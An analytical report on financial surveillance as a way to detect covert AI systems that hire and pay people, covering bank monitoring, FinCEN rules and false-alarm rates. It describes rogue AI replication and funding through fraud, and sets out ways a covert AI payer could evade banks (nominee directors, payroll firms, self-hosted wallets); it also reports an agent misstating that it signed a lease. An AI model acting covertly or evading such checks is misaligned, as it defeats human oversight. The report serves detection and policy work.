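# Financial surveillance as a tripwire for AI systems that hire and pay people

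## How an AI could pay people, and where the payments could be seen

Financial surveillance is the routine process in which banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges identify their customers, monitor how money moves through accounts and report suspicious activity to governments. Lawmakers created the system to catch money launderers and later extended it to terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. It might also detect an AI system that hires and pays people, although lawmakers did not have this use in mind when they wrote the rules.

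An AI system running on a server cannot carry a parcel or plug in a machine, but it can pay someone who can. This report calls a system an AI payer if it decides whom to pay for work and sends the payment, with or without a human's approval. Most AI payers will probably be ordinary business software. The worrying kind is a covert AI payer, which acts without the knowledge or consent of any human entitled to direct it. There is some reason to hope that paying workers would expose such a system. It can send instructions over encrypted apps, but wages usually pass through at least one firm with a legal duty to look at them.

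The worry predates any marketplace where software could hire people. In November 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of AI agents that escape human control, copy themselves onto other computers and earn money to keep running. METR found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable agents doing this on a large scale, and discussed email fraud against businesses as one source of income. In the analysis, agents spend their money mostly on computing power, but they could spend some of it on labour instead.

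### What makes a signal a tripwire

A tripwire is a signal that reliably shows an activity is under way, early enough for someone to act on it. Payments to workers would have to meet four requirements to serve as one:

1. The payments must be visible, so that somebody other than the payer and the worker has a record of them.
2. They must be distinguishable from ordinary activity. Companies pay strangers for small jobs all day long.
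3. The signal must reach someone who understands it. A bank analyst who has never heard of an AI payer may notice an odd account, write it up as probable fraud and move on.
4. It must arrive in time, before the work that mattered is finished.

The tripwire works only if all four requirements are met, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If, for illustration, each requirement held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the payments would expose the AI about 24% of the time. In practice, meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Six months of $25 payments might show a clear pattern that a single payment can't, but by then people have already done six months of work for the payer.

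### Where software can already hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with outside tools) can post jobs and search a list of people willing to run errands for pay. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026. Within two weeks, the platform reported 539,000 registered workers (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*). The count had passed 776,000 by the time a lawyer wrote about the site in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. The site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, so about two-thirds of the sign-ups came in the first two weeks.

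Sign-ups measure willingness to work rather than completed work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The jobs that people complete tend to be small and sometimes baffling. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone in Budapest who held up a sign for two hours for $70, and an offer in Porto of €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, on video, with no reason given. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. This is consistent with *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which counted 676 of 779 listings with a "human" label and 72 with an agent or bot label, though outsiders cannot verify either.

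So machines do not yet do much hiring of their own on the site, but the channel exists, and an agent can operate nearly all of it. Under the developer instructions reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent can either open its own account with a name and an email address, without a human operator, or pair with a human through a code. The agent then sends commands through an API, an interface that lets one program operate another. It can search for workers by skill and price, or post a job with a description, a fee and one to 500 places, then read the applications and choose which to accept.

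Payment goes through escrow: the platform holds the money until the worker has done the job. A standard account receives a link to a checkout page run by Stripe, a payment processor, which is a firm that moves card or bank payments for merchants and platforms. Larger "enterprise" accounts can pay after the work instead. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the requester approves it and releases the money. If the requester does nothing on a job for a named worker, the platform releases the money automatically, two days after the deadline in the documentation's example.

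Cryptocurrency is a second route. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the site's interface, lists the stablecoin USDC as another way to fund escrow. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists cryptocurrency among the ways workers are paid, alongside Stripe payouts and platform credits. But the lawyer writing for JURIST found ordinary card and bank-transfer settlement when he checked the payment page, so it is unclear how widely the crypto option is available. Agents can also read wallet addresses on workers' profiles, so an agent could hire someone through the site and pay them outside it.

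The checkout link is the only step where the instructions call for a human operator to pay. This would do little to stop an agent that already has card details from paying by itself.

RentAHuman's direct rivals were nearly empty when YeckehZaare looked, but the ordinary freelance market may eventually matter more. Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, has put its marketplace inside leading AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026). Some tools don't use a holding account. One listed on Glama, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, has the agent pay the worker directly from its user's cryptocurrency wallet.

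### Authorised and covert payers

An AI can hire staff legitimately. Ryan reported for RetailWire that Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a corporate card, a phone number and an email address, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the concept, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs both workers and guarantees their pay. At a café the company also set up, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

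Some steps still needed a person. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the signing legally required a human notary. Luna's operator could supply people for such steps, but a covert AI would have to find its own, perhaps by hiring them.

Andon's bank sees a small company paying two employees and using a card to buy stock for a gift shop. Nothing in those payments shows that software picked the employees. If an agent in Luna's position used the same card to hire a courier without its operator's knowledge, the bank's entry for that covert hire would look like all the others, because an ordinary card or bank payment carries no record of what the operator knew and agreed to.

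Whether an AI is an authorised or a covert payer does not depend on whether its activity is legal. An AI that recruits couriers on a fraudster's instructions is an authorised payer, because the fraudster knows what it is doing. An AI that persuades a stranger to open a bank account for it is still covert, even if the stranger knows what the AI is doing, because the stranger has no right to direct it.

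This matters for the second of the four requirements. A monitor that could identify every AI payer would still have to work out which ones had permission. When an agent spends its operator's money, the operator can do this much more easily than the bank, perhaps just by reading the card statement. It is harder when an agent has money and accounts that no responsible human is watching.

### What financial firms already have to do

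Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to identify customers, watch their transactions and report suspicions. In the United States, the rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, writes the detailed regulations. They apply to firms such as banks, money transmitters and cryptocurrency exchanges, but not to wallet software that someone runs at home.

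Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify a customer's identity when they open an account, and again later if something changes. For a person, the checks cover name, address, date of birth and identity number; for a company, they also cover the people who own or control it. A KYC check establishes who is responsible for an account, but not who or what decides on the payments afterwards.

Transaction monitoring software compares payments with rules or statistical models to pick out unusual ones. A rule might flag repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which US banks must report them, while a model might compare this month's payments with the customer's habits. Each payment or account the software picks out is called an alert, and a human analyst decides whether it has an innocent explanation.

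If the analyst finds none, the firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to a government financial intelligence unit (FinCEN in the United States). The firm may not tell the customer about the report, and filing it does not in itself stop the payments.

### One payment, from source to worker

Suppose an AI pays $25, by card and through a platform, for a photograph of a shopfront. The money may come from an operator's budget, a customer's payment for work the AI did online, or a scam. The bank or exchange that receives these funds can see the sender and the amount, and can ask the account holder to explain them. Existing monitoring has the most evidence when the money is stolen, because victims complain and their banks pass the complaints along. If the AI earned the money honestly, there would be no such complaints, and its spending alone would have to attract notice.

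The bank that issued the payer's card has a verified name on file and sees a $25 charge, the time and the merchant. It doesn't see the shopfront or the photographer. The name could belong to an operator who approved the job, an operator who doesn't know about it, or someone whose identity the AI used.

The platform has the fullest record. RentAHuman holds the text of the job, the messages, the proof and both accounts, though the requester's account may contain only a name and an email address. *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, lists a staff of only three. Even a careful reader at the platform might miss what a job is for. The JURIST commentary describes how an agent could learn a person's daily routine by splitting the task into errands whose listings each look harmless. One worker notes when someone leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third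 checks which car is parked outside, without any of them seeing the other listings.

The payment processor behind a platform has less information than the platform about the work but more about the money. The freelance marketplace Braintrust, for example, sends freelancers' bank details to a processor such as Stripe or Wise, according to its *Site Service Fees Terms*. Stripe describes a larger arrangement with Handshake AI, a company that pays people to help train AI models. Handshake deposits its funds in one account and pays its trainers every Wednesday, while Stripe verifies their bank accounts, converts the currency and handles cross-border compliance. Such compliance can block whole countries. When the JURIST author tried to register with RentAHuman from Iran, he saw a notice that jobs were not available in his country.

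The payment ends at the worker's bank, where it appears as $25 from a platform or processor, much like any other gig income. The worker knows what the job was but has no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

Escrow splits a payment into two transfers, one from the payer to the platform and one from the platform to the worker. The payer's bank sees the first and the worker's bank sees the second, but neither bank can link them. The platform can, and a payment processor that handles both transfers may be able to. Anyone trying to detect an AI payer on this route will most likely have to work at one of those two firms or ask them for information.

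### Three invented payers

Other routes leave other records, and three invented payers make the differences easier to follow. The amounts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Platform payer | Company payer | Stablecoin payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys each month | 600 tasks | 400 contractors' labour | small jobs from 2,000 people |
| Pays for each | $25 | $3,000 | $100 |
| Monthly total | $15,000 | $1.2 million | $200,000 |
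| Yearly total | $180,000 | $14.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Route | card, then gig platform | bank transfer | self-hosted wallets |

The platform payer buys about 20 errands a day through a site like RentAHuman, at $25 each, the median price per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar found there. To the bank, the card bill of $15,000 a month would look like a small firm's marketing budget. The platform might be more likely to notice it. RentAHuman's founder put the company's recurring revenue at $20,000 a month in its first two weeks, so a customer of this size would probably have stood out at the time if anyone was checking.

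The company payer needs much more paperwork: a registered business, a bank account and at least one human named in the KYC file. But it looks very ordinary, since plenty of firms pay a few hundred contractors $3,000 a month. If it sends the transfers itself, its bank sees 400 names. If it instead pays them through a payroll firm such as Ontop, the bank would see one transfer of $1.2 million, and the payroll firm would hold the 400 names. Those names would still be covered by the rules, because Ontop has registered with FinCEN and one of its companies holds a Florida money transmitter licence. However, the bank and the payroll firm would each see only part of the activity.

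The stablecoin payer uses self-hosted wallets, which are cryptocurrency wallets whose keys are held by the user rather than a firm. No bank or processor sends the money, so nobody runs a KYC check on the sender when the payment is made. Anyone can read the transfers on a public ledger, but it lists addresses instead of names. Names usually appear only at an off-ramp, a place where a worker exchanges the tokens for ordinary money. With 2,000 workers using many exchanges, each exchange might receive a few dozen deposits of $100.

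Any of the three payers could be authorised or covert, and the payments would be the same either way. The totals are also a poor guide to danger. The company payer moves 80 times as much money as the platform payer, and a bank is most likely to question it about the amounts, but it may only be running a call centre. The platform payer could do its most serious harm by paying someone $25 for a single errand.

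## How banks turn payments into alerts

Banks find suspicious payments mainly by comparing a customer's activity with what they expected. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US federal banking regulators, describes the process in a public manual for bank inspectors. Of the three invented payers, the company that pays 400 contractors $3,000 a month each gives a bank the most information, at least when it sends the transfers itself.

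### The customer profile

Monitoring starts when a business opens an account. The bank has to understand what the business does and why it wants the account. FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* calls the result a customer risk profile. The bank uses this profile as a baseline for judging later payments.

The bank asks for more information from customers who seem riskier. For a low-risk customer, the type of business and the type of account may be enough. From a riskier one, the bank may want financial statements, the source of the money, the names of major customers and suppliers, and an estimate of how much the business will send and receive. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would push banks to match their scrutiny more closely to risk, with lighter treatment for demonstrably low-risk customers, according to BDO (2026), an accounting firm that tracks anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN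 had not finalised the rule by August.

If the paying company truthfully tells its bank that it runs an outsourced call centre and will pay several hundred contractors a month, its payments will match the bank's profile of it from the start. The manual's suggested questions cover the customer's owners, money and trade, but not who or what will choose the contractors.

Profiles can also become outdated. Banks don't have to update them on a fixed schedule, and usually update them when something changes, such as the owner or the pattern of payments. If an AI took over the payroll of an established company and kept paying similar amounts to similar people, the bank would have no reason to update the company's profile.

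### Fixed rules

Larger banks monitor transactions mostly with software. It pulls data directly from the bank's main records, including deposits, withdrawals, wire transfers, cash machine transactions and automated clearing house (ACH) payments, the batch transfers that US employers commonly use for payroll. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* also describes simpler methods, in which staff refer odd behaviour they notice and analysts read daily or monthly reports of large or foreign transfers.

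A fixed rule compares payments with a threshold that the bank has chosen. These are some common types, with what each would find in the company payer's account:

| Rule | Data it uses | Company payer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | size of each payment and total over a period | $3,000 each, $1.2 million a month |
| Speed | number of payments in a day or week | one burst of 400 each month |
| Structuring | repeated cash transactions just under $10,000 | nothing, because it uses no cash |
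| Many recipients | number of different people paid | 400 |
| Rapid pass-through | time between money arriving and leaving | a match if it pays wages as soon as clients pay it |
| Round amounts | the figures themselves | every payment |

So the company payer could set off several rules in its first month. *Appendix F* of the FFIEC manual lists red flags that call for a closer look, including transfers in round thousand-dollar amounts, unexplained or repetitive transfers, and a single company paying an unusually large number and variety of recipients. The manual puts the last of these under shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no real business.

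But every payroll pays many people similar amounts on the same day. Investigating all of them would take up most of a bank's time, so it has to treat employers differently. The manual allows a bank to apply one rule to all accounts and then more refined criteria to particular groups. Once the bank has classed the company payer as an employer, it expects 400 payments at the end of the month and might find a month without them more unusual.

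The best-known US reporting rule applies to cash transactions over $10,000. According to FFIEC's *Transactions of Exempt Persons*, it covers only coins and paper money, so the company payer's $1.2 million in electronic wages would produce no such report. Banks can also exempt some employers that pay in cash. A firm that frequently withdraws more than $10,000 to pay its US employees can qualify as a "payroll customer" after two months with the bank, or sooner if the bank has assessed the risk. The exemption suggests that regulators consider payroll ordinary, but it covers only the cash reports, and the bank must still watch the account for suspicious activity.

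### Comparisons, models and sanctions lists

More sophisticated systems compare a customer with its own past and with similar customers. They use the same payment data plus profile details such as the type of business. The manual warns against relying on past activity alone, because an account whose activity has always been unusual will look consistent. Its example is a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash, when a normal one would withdraw cash to pay its customers.

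Peer comparison is probably a harder test for the company payer than any fixed rule. The bank can check whether other call centres of this size pay $3,000 per person, buy phone services and receive money from business clients. But an AI that actually ran a call centre might pass, because it would be buying the same labour at the same market price.

Network models analyze links between accounts, such as payments or a shared address, phone number or device. They can detect patterns such as one account paying many, or money passing through several accounts and returning to where it started. The company payer, with its 400 contractors, fits the first pattern, but so does any employer. A network model would have more to detect if the contractors were fake and passed their pay back to a single account. Real strangers who spend their wages on rent and groceries don't create that pattern. A single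 bank also sees only part of the network, since most of the contractors will have accounts elsewhere.

Machine-learning models come in two broad kinds. Some are trained on past cases that analysts judged suspicious. No bank is likely to have confirmed examples of AI payers to train on, so such a model would flag one only if it resembled something else, such as a fraudster. Other models learn what normal accounts look like and score each account by how far it departs from the norm. These don't need examples of AI payers, and they might flag one that hires at strange hours or pays an odd mix of people, but an analyst still has to work out why the account is unusual.

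In sanctions screening, the bank compares the names and countries in a payment with government lists of people, firms and places that its customers may not pay. It usually does this before the money leaves, whereas much transaction monitoring happens afterwards. Screening could stop a payment to a contractor who is on a list or in an embargoed country. It would not flag an AI payer using an unlisted company and unlisted workers, because there is no list of AI payers.

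### What an analyst has to decide

An alert only brings the account to an analyst, who then needs a legally recognised reason for suspicion. For transactions totalling $5,000 or more, the reasons FFIEC gives include suspected money laundering or other illegal activity, and suspected attempts by the customer to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. Another is that the transaction either has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

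The company payer could satisfy the analyst on all of these points. Its money comes from clients, and it pays by ordinary transfer. If the analyst asks what the payments are for, the company can produce 400 contracts, which are genuine because the contractors did the work. The analyst could answer every legal question correctly without learning that software chose all 400 people.

AML monitoring is poorly suited to the problem of AI payers mainly because the law covers where money came from and whether its use is lawful, but not who or what decided to pay. Even if an analyst learned that an AI had made the decision, that alone would not be suspicious. Many companies use software to schedule wages and approve invoices, and Andon Labs' agent Luna hired shop staff with its operator's full knowledge.

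The "no reasonable explanation" test is broad. A bank can report payments that make no sense without naming a crime or having a theory about AI. It could therefore report an AI payer that behaved strangely, even though nobody designed the reporting system for that purpose. Whether it would do so depends on how strange the AI's behaviour is. A careless AI might pay hundreds of people for no reason it could give. If an AI was trying to look ordinary and could answer the bank's emails promptly with invoices attached, the bank probably wouldn't report it.

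### Where the bank would have a reason to act

Monitoring has more chance of working when something about the money or the business is wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suspicion can start with a victim rather than the bank, most clearly when the money is stolen. If the company payer funds its wages through email fraud, victims will complain and police may ask the payer's bank for records. The manual says a grand jury subpoena, a court demand for evidence, should lead the bank to review the customer's account. The bank doesn't need to find anything odd about the payroll first.

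Banks find unexplained money harder to judge. FFIEC's list of red flags includes a customer who receives large, frequent deposits from online payment systems but has no apparent online business. An AI that earned its money through thousands of small online jobs might fit this description if its company had said it was a construction business, but the deposits would make sense if the company had said it sold online services.

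A company may also have too little visible activity. A call centre with 400 contractors normally buys headsets, software and phone lines, and its clients pay it under contracts. If the account shows $1.2 million arriving from one unexplained source and leaving as wages, with no other spending, an analyst should wonder what the company does. The manual's flags for shell companies include payments with no stated purpose and an address that belongs only to a registered agent, a firm that receives official mail for companies. But many honest firms work remotely and own almost nothing, so these signs are weak evidence.

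Payments may also not match the account holder's type of business. Any analyst who read the account would find it absurd for a bakery to pay 400 people in 30 countries, but not for a call centre to also pay a few couriers. The mismatch rule is therefore weakest for the errands that might matter most, since an AI could need only a few unusual jobs among hundreds of routine ones.

In all four situations, an AI payer would look much the same to the bank as a human criminal. If the AI avoided all four, the bank would see what looked like an ordinary payroll. FFIEC accepts that banks can't detect every illicit transaction, and payments that look like a lawful payroll are harder to detect than most.

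### Can governments tell banks to watch hiring?

On May 19, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Treasury to warn banks about businesses employing people without permission to work in the US. On June 5, FinCEN (2026) and three other regulators issued a joint advisory. The advisory is a reasonable test of whether banks can recognise a type of hiring from payments.

In the arrangement the advisory describes, an employer makes a deal with a labour broker, who sets up a shell company, sometimes in another person's name. The employer writes cheques to the shell company for services such as painting or drywall. The broker turns the money into cash or moves it through the company's account, keeps 4% to 10%, and pays the workers in cash, by cheque or through a payment app. Nobody withholds payroll tax. In one case, a group of shell companies cashed about $89 million in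 cheques for construction subcontractors between 2015 and 2022. FinCEN notes that legitimate labour brokers also recruit workers and handle payroll for employers.

The advisory lists 18 red flags. All but the first concern agriculture, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing. The table shortens each flag and compares it with an AI payer, assuming, where the industry matters, that the payer operates in one of these.

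| Customer | Red flag | Would an AI payer fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Social Security number doesn't match official records | Yes, if it used a false identity |
| Individual | Self-employed person with a foreign passport or taxpayer number receives many company cheques, then withdraws structured cash or writes small cheques | No, unless a human middleman paid the workers this way |
| Individual | Regularly cashes many company cheques at a check casher or similar business | No |
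| Individual | Receives regular payment-app transfers from a small, new company | Possibly, in a worker's account |
| Individual | Worker's account, opened with a taxpayer number for people without a Social Security number, does little except send money abroad | No; this says nothing about the payer |
| Individual | Opens a company account using a commercial mailbox as the address | Possibly; software needs no office |
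| Individual | Opens a new company's account with a foreign passport or taxpayer number and has no history in the industry | Possibly, for a hired director |
| Individual | Tells bank staff that unusually large cash withdrawals or cashed cheques are for payroll | No |
| Large company | Has a record of immigration violations at its worksites | No, unless it took over such a firm |
| Large company | Does a lot of business but has little payroll | Possibly, if it pays contractors from another account |
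| Large company | Pays too little payroll tax for its apparent workforce | Possibly, but so might a firm that uses contractors |
| Large company | Writes repeated cheques to a few new companies with little online presence | Only if it paid through a front company by cheque |
| Large company | Has recently insured only a few workers against injury, too few for its business | Unlikely |
| Small company | Owners have no history with the company or industry, and may have fraud convictions | Possibly, with a hired owner |
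| Small company | Receives large client deposits but makes few payments to tax authorities or a payroll firm | Possibly, if it paid contractors directly |
| Small company | Makes large cash withdrawals with a companion or an armoured car | No |
| Small company | Regularly writes many cheques under $1,000 to different people, who cash them | No; it pays many people, but electronically |
| Small company | Is less than two years old, with little online presence and signs of being a shell | Possibly |

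Ten of the 18 flags could fit an AI payer in some circumstances, but most of these describe a new company with little paperwork and would fit many start-ups run by people equally well. The flags more specific to the scheme mostly involve cash and cheques, which an AI has little reason to use. FinCEN says that no single flag determines whether activity is suspicious, and tells banks to consider the customer's history and normal business practice.

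There is some evidence that this kind of warning helps banks look for a particular kind of payroll. FinCEN published a notice about payroll fraud in construction in August 2023, and by its count financial firms reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to such schemes in 2025. That figure covers suspected rather than confirmed fraud, and it doesn't show how much banks would have reported without the notice. It also predates the 2026 advisory. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that many of the 2026 warnings repeat earlier ones.

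The advisory creates no new legal duties, but American Banker's *Regulators issue guidance on detecting illicit payrolls* reports that it encourages banks to look hard at accounts connected with unauthorised employment. FinCEN also asks banks to put a key term in their reports, which should help its staff find the relevant ones. A similar term for suspected AI payers would be easy to create and would make reports more likely to reach someone who understood them.

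FinCEN can evidently direct banks' attention to new subjects at short notice. In May 2026 it also warned about human trafficking around the football World Cup and about Iranian procurement networks, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). Describing an AI payer's account would be much harder. Knowingly hiring people without work authorisation has been illegal in the United States since 1986, and employers who do it often evade payroll tax as well. Hiding these offences produces the cash withdrawals, odd cheques and missing tax payments that the flags describe. Hiring by AI isn't an offence in itself, and a covert AI payer could pay its taxes and keep honest books. An advisory about AI payers would probably have to rely on signs of a shell company until investigators had real cases to learn from.

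### Companies and the people who front them

The company payer needs a human in its bank's file, and one way to get one is to hire a director. Under the manual, the bank has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company. The US rule also requires the name of a person who controls the company. A willing director can supply a real passport and signature, so the identity check succeeds even if the director never makes a decision.

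The AI payer could still be covert, since the director has no right to tell it what to do, but the bank would see a named officer who accepts responsibility for every payment. Regulators have long known about nominees, people who lend their names to companies that others control, and the FFIEC warns that owners may use nominee services to hide behind shell companies. A bank that suspects a nominee will normally look for a hidden human owner, but in this case there isn't one.

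Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, argues in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) that an AI agent could set up a company online with a false name and a fake passport image, or hire a nominee to do it in person. He suggests that "humanless companies" may already exist, but gives no example. He proposes requiring each company to have at least one verified human who is legally liable for it, suspending remote registration until officials can reliably detect fakes, and repeating the identity check whenever ownership changes.

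The in-person check would make fake identities harder to use, but a hired nominee could still turn up. Making nominees liable for the company's actions might do more, because a person who could lose money or go to prison has a reason to ask what the company does, and may refuse the job or report it. This depends on how well the nominee understands the risk, and people already front companies for human criminals even though they often face legal penalties for it.

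### What the government knows about owners

The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, created a Treasury database of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a business. Police could use it to trace the people behind shell companies. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting their owners. On August 11, 2026, it made the exemption permanent through its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), which took effect three days later.

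Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. US citizens and other US persons no longer have to appear in the database, and FinCEN plans to delete the information it already holds on them. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change relieves millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

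Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the rule. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), it exempts 99.9% of businesses, and FinCEN intends to finish deleting their data by February 2027. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. US companies remain exempt in the meantime, but their duty to report could return if the states win, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

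BDO explains that when the payer is a company, its bank must still identify the company's owners, because this duty comes from a separate rule that the August change does not affect. FinCEN loosened that rule in February 2026. Banks previously had to check a company's owners every time it opened a new account. They now have to do so only when it opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt what they know about the owners, or when their own risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

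Individual banks still have the names on file, but an investigator who suspects a director can no longer count on one national database to show which other companies that person owns. This would matter most if a covert AI used the same few people to front many companies. It would matter less for a single company with a willing nominee, because the database would probably have contained the nominee's name and nothing about the AI.

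### When a payroll firm pools the payments

Many real companies pay wages through a payroll firm. If the company payer did the same, the bank would see only one monthly transfer, which wouldn't trigger the many-recipients rule. The bank might still question the size of the transfer, but a large regular payment to a licensed payroll firm has an obvious explanation. In the 2026 advisory, FinCEN treats a lack of payments to tax authorities or a payroll firm as a red flag, so using a payroll firm may make the company look more normal.

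The payroll firm usually has some description of the work as well as the names. It knows less about where the money came from, because the money arrives from an ordinary bank account. The payroll firm's bank sees money from many employers going in and wages for thousands of people coming out. It would need the payroll firm's records to work out which employer paid which worker.

Regulators know that intermediaries can weaken monitoring. FFIEC's red flags include large ACH payments that outside service providers start for businesses the bank has not properly checked, and several layers of providers that seem unnecessary. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, alleging that the bank had expanded its payment-processing business from 2020, with more cross-border payments, without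 adding enough controls. The order, described by Gibson Dunn, concerns the bank's AML programme in general and doesn't mention AI payers.

The company's bank and the payroll firm could learn more by comparing records. US law protects financial firms from liability when they share certain information about suspected crimes, and in June 2026 FinCEN clarified that this protection covers suspected fraud, even before a firm has identified any stolen money. The two firms could therefore share information if they suspected that email scams were funding the payroll. If the only unusual thing about the payroll was that an AI had chosen the workers, neither firm would have a suspected crime to share information about.

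## False alarms when the target is rare

Even if a bank built a detector for covert AI payers that performed well by the industry's standards, nearly all of its alerts would probably be wrong, because ordinary businesses far outnumber covert AI payers. Four rates determine how many would be wrong, and two different things, both called "false positives", are often confused in published claims about monitoring.

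### Four rates

The base rate is the share of monitored accounts that belong to covert AI payers, the target here. Recall is the share of those accounts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

Many people in banking use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong (100% minus precision), rather than the share of honest customers who are flagged. The two numbers can be very different. For example, a bank with 100,000 honest customers and 50 launderers might use software that flags 960 of the honest customers and 40 of the launderers. Then 96% of the 1,000 alerts are wrong, although the software has flagged fewer than 1% of the honest customers. A critic could give this system's false-positive rate as 96% and a salesman could give it as about 1%, and both would be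 using the term in a normal way.

*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), a review of the field, may have confused the share of alerts that are false with the share of innocent cases that are flagged. It reports false positives below 3% for one machine-learning system, compared with more than 95% for rule-based systems. The 95% has to be a share of alerts, since no bank could run a system that flagged 95% of its honest customers. But the 3% may well be a share of innocent cases, which is what "false-positive rate" normally means in machine learning. If so, the comparison is of little use to a bank. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of 10 million accounts would produce 300,000 false alerts.

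### From base rate to precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the four rates. Take N accounts, of which a share b belong to covert AI payers. If the detector's recall is r, it correctly flags N × b × r accounts. If its false-positive rate is f, it also wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

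precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When the target is very rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is almost 1. The false-positive rate then dominates the result.

Suppose that 10 of 10 million business accounts belong to covert AI payers. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts.

| | Covert AI payers | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,990,000 |
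| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |

So about one alert in 1,250 is correct. Better recall would hardly change this. Even if the detector caught all 10 payers, only about one alert in 1,000 would be correct. To reach 10% precision while catching the same 8 payers, the detector could raise only about 72 false alerts, which means flagging one innocent account in 139,000 instead of one in 1,000.

The base rate matters just as much. If 10,000 of the accounts belonged to covert AI payers, about 44% of the original detector's alerts would be correct. Monitoring would therefore work best once the problem was already widespread, which is a weakness in a tripwire because it is meant to give early warning.

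Still, 10,000 false alerts is not many by banking standards. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large US banks, found that 19 of its members reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. In *The state of AML compliance in 2026*, a survey by the market research firm Liminal, 53% of banks said they spend an hour or more on each alert. At one hour each, 10,000 alerts would take one analyst about five years, or 60 analysts about a month. Many governments would think this well worth the analysts' time if it reliably found eight AI systems acting without anyone's permission.

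An hour of review has to be enough to tell whether a flagged business is a covert AI payer. In sanctions screening of wires and accounts, the Bank Policy Institute's members reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, so sanctioned customers are even rarer than the covert AI payers in the example. Banks can cope because an analyst can dismiss most false matches by comparing a customer's name and birth date with those on the list. An analyst looking at a well-kept payroll has nothing similar to check. If review can't separate the 8 covert payers from the 10,000 other businesses, all 10,008 remain suspects.

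A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. Running another test with the same 80% and 0.1% rates on the flagged accounts would then leave about 6 covert payers and 10 innocent businesses. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a two-stage detector for money laundering, in which a machine-learning model corrects the mistakes of a cruder rule-based system. But two detectors that use the same payment data tend to make the same mistakes. They would probably both flag an innocent remote company that owns nothing and pays 400 people in round amounts. The second test needs different information, such as the messages on a gig platform or an interview with a worker.

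### What the published figures measure

Nobody has run a detector for AI systems that covertly pay people, so the nearest evidence comes from money laundering detection. That evidence is patchier than the percentages quoted confidently in the trade press suggest.

The Bank Policy Institute's survey is the most detailed US source, though its data are from 2017. The 19 banks each had between about $50 billion and more than $500 billion in assets, and together employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work. They filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports from 16 million alerts, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that recorded law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up.

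A later Bank Policy Institute statement applies the second figure, 4%, to all 640,000 reports, although it came only from the banks that kept such records. The figure also measures contact with the bank rather than usefulness, because an investigator can read a report without calling the bank that filed it. A low figure helps the institute's case that the current rules are outdated.

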